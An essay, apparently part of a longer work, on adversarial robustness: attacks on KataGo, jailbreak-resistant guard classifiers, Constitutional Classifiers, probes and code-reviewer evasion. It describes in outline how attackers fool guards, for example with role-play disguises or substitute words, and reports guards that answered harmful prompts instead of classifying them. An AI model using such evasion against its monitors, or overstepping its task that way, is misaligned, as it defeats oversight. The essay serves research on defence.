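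They repeated the training against the protected program and found a different attack. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often falls only one move before the capture. This cyclic attack also worked on KataGo without the rule.

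| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching about 2,400 times as many positions made the attacker win less often, but KataGo still lost most games, and each move took over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. Extra computation at the time of use helped, as it did for language models, but it did not solve the problem.

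The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a blind spot that other Go programs share. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team studied its games and learned to use the strategy without a computer. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start.

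### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers responded with mild adversarial training. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against one later version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version, even when that version searched 4,096 positions per move. That version also had a deeper network, with 60 blocks of layers, so more depth and some adversarial training together did not remove the weakness.

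In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence after KataGo had received over twice as much of the special training. They also tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The table shows how new attackers did against the defended programs.

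| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo searches per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from cyclic positions, to December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from cyclic positions, to December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from cyclic positions, to May 2024 | cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
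| Nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. Training this attacker took 6% of the computation used for the defended program. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

After each of the nine rounds, KataGo won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just faced. The separately trained attacker in the last row is the better test, because KataGo had never practised against it or its predecessors. That attacker used less than 5% as much computation as the defence. Tseng and colleagues found that the attacks differed mainly in the shape of the ring and of the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences, but each was enough to overcome KataGo's earlier training.

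The remaining defence was a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across the board and so might have trouble following a long chain of stones around a ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, this program was just short of superhuman strength and still lost to the original cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself may never learn to correct a mistake that its opponent shares.

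The defences did make new attacks take more computation to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project. Wang and colleagues think that much more adversarial training might eventually make the computation needed to exploit KataGo impractical. The first hand-written rule may already have made attacks somewhat harder to find, since the cyclic attack took about 109 times as much training as the passing attack, although part of that increase came from training against opponents that search.

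### What a Go program lacks

Go should be a favourable case for robustness. Opponents can make only legal moves, and the program has far more skill than it needs to beat them. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no built-in trade-off between ordinary and robust performance, unlike the task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which every accurate classifier was fragile. KataGo's failure therefore shows that even extreme skill on ordinary inputs does not ensure robustness.

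The failure supports only part of the argument that resisting attacks requires generality. KataGo had learned a shortcut for judging whether groups are safe, and an opponent found positions where it fails. Retraining on those positions protected KataGo only until the opponent found new ones. But to resist such attacks, KataGo needs a better understanding of Go. Tseng and colleagues describe the missing feature as the cyclic shape, which amateurs learn easily. A short conventional program can follow a ring of stones of any shape and count the empty points next to it exactly. Judging whether the group will survive the next twenty moves is harder, but still requires only an understanding of Go.

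A representation can be general because it covers every variant of one situation, or because it is useful for many different tasks. KataGo lacked the first kind of generality, and these experiments don't show that it needed the second. People may spot the danger so easily because they have seen rings and fences all their lives, in which case training on other tasks might help a Go program too. Tseng and colleagues did not test this.

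### Small and large guard classifiers

Go is an unusually narrow domain, whereas a guard classifier has to recognise harmful requests or answers in ordinary language, on almost any subject. If services need more general knowledge to withstand attacks, this should be easier to see in guard classifiers than in Go, and larger guards should do better.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reported the opposite. He tested ten public guard classifiers on 1,445 prompts: 510 harmless and 935 harmful, with many of the harmful ones disguised as role-play or professional questions. Two families included two sizes of the same version, and in both the smaller guard was more accurate. The last column below is the unweighted average of the two columns before it.

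| Guard | Parameters | Overall accuracy | Harmless prompts allowed | Harmful prompts flagged | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 62.4% | 94.3% | 44.9% | 69.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 54.7% | 95.9% | 32.2% | 64.1% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 1 billion | 59.9% | 64.1% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 8 billion | 48.4% | 97.3% | 21.8% | 59.6% |

At least for LlamaGuard, the figures have a simpler explanation than Young's suggestion that smaller guards may be less prone to overfitting. Nearly two-thirds of the prompts were harmful, so a guard can raise its overall accuracy by flagging often. Flagging every prompt would score 64.7%, more than any of these four guards. The small LlamaGuard flags far more harmful prompts than the large one, but it also flags 36% of the harmless ones, compared with 3% for the large one. When both kinds of prompt count equally,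 the accuracy gap between the two shrinks from 11.5 points to 1.3.

Young did not set the guards' thresholds so that all of them flagged the same share of harmless prompts, so this was not a controlled test of size. The small ShieldGemma's accuracy also varied with the wording of the instructions, from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven templates. That 20.7-point range is much wider than the 7.7-point gap between the small and larger versions. Young did not try the other templates on the larger ShieldGemma or the larger LlamaGuard. The tests also don't measure what a determined attacker could achieve, because every guard received the same prompts and nobody revised them after a failure.

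Young also wrote 145 new prompts that could not have been in the guards' training data. Qwen3Guard, the most accurate guard overall, got 91.0% of the published prompts right but only 33.8% of the new ones. The drop fits the idea that guards learn shortcuts, since most of the new prompts used a plausible professional reason to hide their purpose. But some of the labels are debatable. One of Young's examples of a harmful prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information), which a security trainer might also ask. The larger ShieldGemma got 29.7% of the new prompts right and the smaller one got 27.6%, a difference well within the margin of error.

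*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a bigger comparison, gives a different ranking. It scored 19 guards on over 100,000 safe and unsafe examples built from more than 150 real safety policies, in areas such as finance, education and social media. Its measure was F1, which combines the share of unsafe examples that a guard flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The larger ShieldGemma beat the smaller one in all 12 groups of examples for which the paper reports scores, while the larger LlamaGuard-3 beat its smaller version in five and lost in seven.

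However, the small LlamaGuard's F1 was between 46% and 52% in every group, and random guessing would score about 50% if half of the examples are unsafe. Its seven wins are therefore weak evidence that it judges content well. In most of those groups, the large guard scored lower because it flagged too few of the unsafe examples. In law, it caught slightly more of them than the small guard but scored lower because more of its flags were wrong. Kang and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not guarantee better moderation. They also found that most guards, including large ones, remained vulnerable to attacks that a program had optimised against them.

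### Guards that change their minds about the same sentence

Another way to look for shortcuts is to reword a text without changing its meaning. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model paraphrase a chatbot's answers, then checked whether each guard's verdict changed. One guard gave a short refusal a safety score of 0.98 and a differently worded one 0.41. No attacker chose these paraphrases, so the results are a lower bound on how often an attacker could flip a verdict by rewording.

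Pinneri and Louizos then retrained the guards to give every paraphrase of an answer nearly the same score. They needed no new human labels, because the target came from each guard's own scores. Using the average as the target made the guards more consistent but less accurate, partly because it pushed them towards calling everything safe. A target that leaned towards the less safe scores in most cases avoided this. The table shows the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict.

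| Guard | Large, before | Small, before | Large, after | Small, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 (8 and 1 billion parameters) | 44.5% | 50.9% | 24.7% | 18.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8 and 2 billion) | 27.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% | 15.2% |
| ShieldGemma (9 and 2 billion) | 29.8% | 35.0% | 15.7% | 6.5% |

Before the retraining, the larger guard was steadier in all three families, though only slightly for Granite Guardian. Afterwards, the smaller guard was steadier in two of them. Training for the specific weakness made more difference than an eightfold increase in size. The same pattern appeared in the Pythia spam classifiers, where even the smallest model learned to withstand a known attack.

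These percentages are averages over three groups of answers, some of which may have been very small. Pinneri and Louizos sorted the answers into groups by the guard's original score. A consistent guard can also be inaccurate. The small ShieldGemma, the most consistent guard after training, was right about only 49% of answers on a separate safety benchmark. The large guards had mixed results on styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. The large Granite Guardian changed its verdict less often on answers it had originally rated clearly unsafe, but more often on the other two groups.

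### Guards that reuse a general model

The AI company Anthropic has built guards for a harder setting, in which attackers look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a language model to answer many kinds of harmful questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one that checks what the user writes and one that checks the model's answer as it appears. Their training examples are largely synthetic. Developers list the kinds of content to allow and block, and use this list, called the constitution, to generate examples of both. They also vary the examples and add large numbers of harmless ones, so that the classifiers learn to block attacks without blocking ordinary users.

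This uses the training data to address the endless series of shortcuts. When a new kind of attack appears, the developers can update the list and generate new examples. Broad knowledge goes into producing the training set, and the finished classifier still has one bounded task.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that is a clearer example of a guard that needs more context. An attacker can ask a model to disguise its answer, for instance by replacing dangerous terms with harmless ones, so that a classifier that reads only the answer cannot detect the harm. The newer exchange classifier also reads the conversation that led to the answer, which may explain what the substitute words stand for. The attack did push the service to use more of its input, as one would expect from the argument from attack to generality, but the classifier still returned a single judgement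 about harm.

Reading everything with a large classifier is expensive, so the developers use a cascade. A cheap classifier checks every exchange, and a more expensive one checks only what the first has flagged. If the first costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first flags a share $q$ of exchanges, the average cost is

$$c_1 + q\,c_2.$$

Suppose the first classifier adds 1% to the compute needed to run the language model, the second adds 25%, and 5% of exchanges go on to the second. The average extra compute is then $1\% + 0.05 \times 25\%$, or 2.25%. This saving makes the system less robust, because an attack that gets past the first classifier never reaches the second. The first must therefore catch nearly every attack, although it can raise many false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* cites a similar arrangement at OpenAI, whose first tier only decides whether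 a text concerns biology. This is much easier than deciding whether the text is dangerous, and a classifier is probably harder to fool about it.

The cheapest component is an activation probe. While a language model processes a text, it computes thousands of internal values, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them. In the simplest version, it gives a text the score

$$s = w\cdot h + b,$$

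where $h$ is the list of internal values and $w$ and $b$ are the only numbers to train. With 8,000 internal values, the probe has 8,001 parameters. The general model has already done the work of interpreting the text, so the probe costs almost nothing to run.

The probe is tiny, but it would be useless without the large model that supplies its input, so the size of the service depends partly on whether that model is counted. A company that already runs such a model can add a narrow service with hardly any extra capacity, but a company that wanted only the service would have to pay for the whole model.

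A probe can also inherit the weaknesses of the model below it. An attacker who corrupts the model's internal values can cause errors in every component that uses them, as happened to LLaVA when it used CLIP's ordinary image encoder. The guard does have one advantage, because the attacker must hide the harmful request from the probe while still getting the language model to answer it. A model that interprets the request well enough to answer it probably carries signs of this in the values the probe reads.

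*Constitutional Classifiers++* concludes that these guards are robust and efficient enough for everyday use. This is the developers' own judgement, although people also spent thousands of hours trying to break the earlier system. The guards' success suggests that a guard on a limited subject can resist attacks in practice. It doesn't show how large the guard must be, since that would require comparing guards of different sizes under the same attacks.

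### Edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged

Changes that leave the correct answer the same are easier to define for code than for photographs or sentences. A programmer can rename variables, reorder steps that don't depend on each other, or insert lines that never run. The program then looks different but behaves exactly as before, so a code reviewer's correct verdict can't change. Image researchers can't be as sure that the correct answer stays the same, since some attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures changed what people saw in them.

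Such edits would expose a reviewer that had learned shortcuts. If vulnerable files in its training set often used certain function names, renaming the functions might be enough to get a flaw past it. Thornton's test with reassuring comments does not settle this, because he did not change the executable code, and a reviewer might have learned to ignore comments but still depend on names.

Developers can remove much of this freedom before the file reaches the reviewer. A short program can delete the comments, rename every variable to v1, v2 and so on, and put the code into a standard layout. Files that differ only in these ways then become identical, so an attack that uses only those edits cannot change the verdict, however small the model is.

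But no program can remove every difference of this kind. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no general procedure can always decide whether two programs behave the same way, so an author with enough freedom can find a version that the clean-up step misses. The company could respond by rejecting any file that its analysis tool can't analyse and asking the author to simplify it. A small reviewer could then be robust, although the company would turn away some harmless code. If the company has to accept any code at all, the reviewer must work out what unfamiliar programs do, and the argument that resisting attacks requires a more general model becomes much stronger.

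### Asking for less

The service can also be limited to fewer possible answers. Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, tested whether this makes an image classifier more robust. A classifier with fewer answers also has fewer ways to be wrong, so they designed the experiment to measure the same decision every time.

The researchers chose one CIFAR-10 class as the target, for example dogs, and put the other nine in a random order. The first network learned only to tell dogs from everything else. The next learned to distinguish dogs, one other class and a combined class of the remaining eight, and so on up to a network that learned all ten classes separately. All the networks received adversarial training on the same pictures, and only the labels differed. An attack counted as a success only if it made the network mistake a dog for something else or something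 else for a dog. The researchers repeated the procedure for 20 random orders of the classes.

With adversarial training, networks that had learned fewer classes were more robust. Going from ten classes to six made little difference, but going down to four or two helped considerably. Without adversarial training, networks that had learned more classes were slightly more accurate at telling dogs from other things in ordinary pictures, so the detailed labels did give them useful information.

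This is some evidence against the claim that robust models need more general representations. A network that learns ten classes has to encode more about each picture than one that only detects dogs, yet it was worse at resisting attacks on dog detection. One possible explanation is that a network of fixed size may have less capacity for each class boundary when it has to make all ten classes robust. In that case, a larger network might recover the lost robustness, and narrowing the task would be a substitute for increasing the network's size.

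Qian and colleagues then tried to keep the benefit while recognising all ten classes. They trained ten networks, one for each class, and chose the answer of the most confident one. The table compares this combination with a single network under 20 steps of PGD with the limit of 8/255.

| Architecture | Single network | Ten networks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 30.3% | 33.6% |
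| ResNet-18 | 43.2% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.9% | 44.7% |

The gains are small, and the combination has about ten times as many parameters as the single network, so breaking a broad task into narrow ones did not save capacity overall. PGD is also a weaker test than AutoAttack, and a combination of networks can be hard to attack with standard methods. Qian and colleagues designed attacks specifically for the combination, but a gain of one point could easily disappear under a stronger attack.

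The first experiment is more relevant to a narrow service because it often doesn't need all the classes. A code reviewer that only has to mark files for human attention could be easier to defend than one that must also name the type of flaw. Qian and colleagues tested only images, so it is uncertain whether the result carries over to code.

### General knowledge without general aims

Some services will still need broad knowledge to withstand attack. This would not by itself undermine Drexler's picture, because he never required a service's knowledge to be narrow. His main example is translation. To translate well, a system needs to know something about sport, chemistry, jokes and human motives, but its task is still to turn one piece of text into another. He cites a Google system that learned to translate between 12 pairs of languages with no more parameters than a system for a single pair.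 It encoded sentences with the same meaning similarly whatever their language, so its representation was general across languages even though its task was bounded.

A service that uses general representations therefore does not have to pursue general goals. A guard classifier might need to know a good deal of chemistry to recognise a dangerous question, but that knowledge gives it no reason to seek resources, resist being switched off or plan beyond the message it is classifying. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years* later restates Drexler's model, extends it to large language models and again places general intelligence in flexible systems of services.

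A narrow service can still act outside its task. Young found that two of the ten guards sometimes answered the harmful prompts they were supposed to flag instead of classifying them. Nemotron-Safety, an NVIDIA guard with 8 billion parameters, did this in 13.6% of its responses, and a Granite Guardian model with 5 billion parameters did it in 11.1%. Some of these responses contained the kind of content that guards are meant to block. Young suggests this probably happened because the developers had adapted these guards from general chat assistants, and certain prompts brought back the older behaviour.

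These guards had kept an ability that their task did not require, and they could use it because they could write free text. They had not acquired aims of their own. The developers could prevent this failure by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number, as Howe and colleagues did with their spam classifiers. No prompt could then make the guard write an answer, though it would keep its general knowledge of language and an attacker could still make it give the wrong verdict.

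Drexler leaves open how many tasks can be handled the way translation is. He expects broad knowledge to be harmless in itself for work as varied as driving a car and planning a city's transport, but warns that similar knowledge could create enormous risks in an autonomous corporation that maximises profit without constraint. These cases differ in the task and in what the system is allowed to do, and neither changes when an attacker forces a service to learn more about the world.
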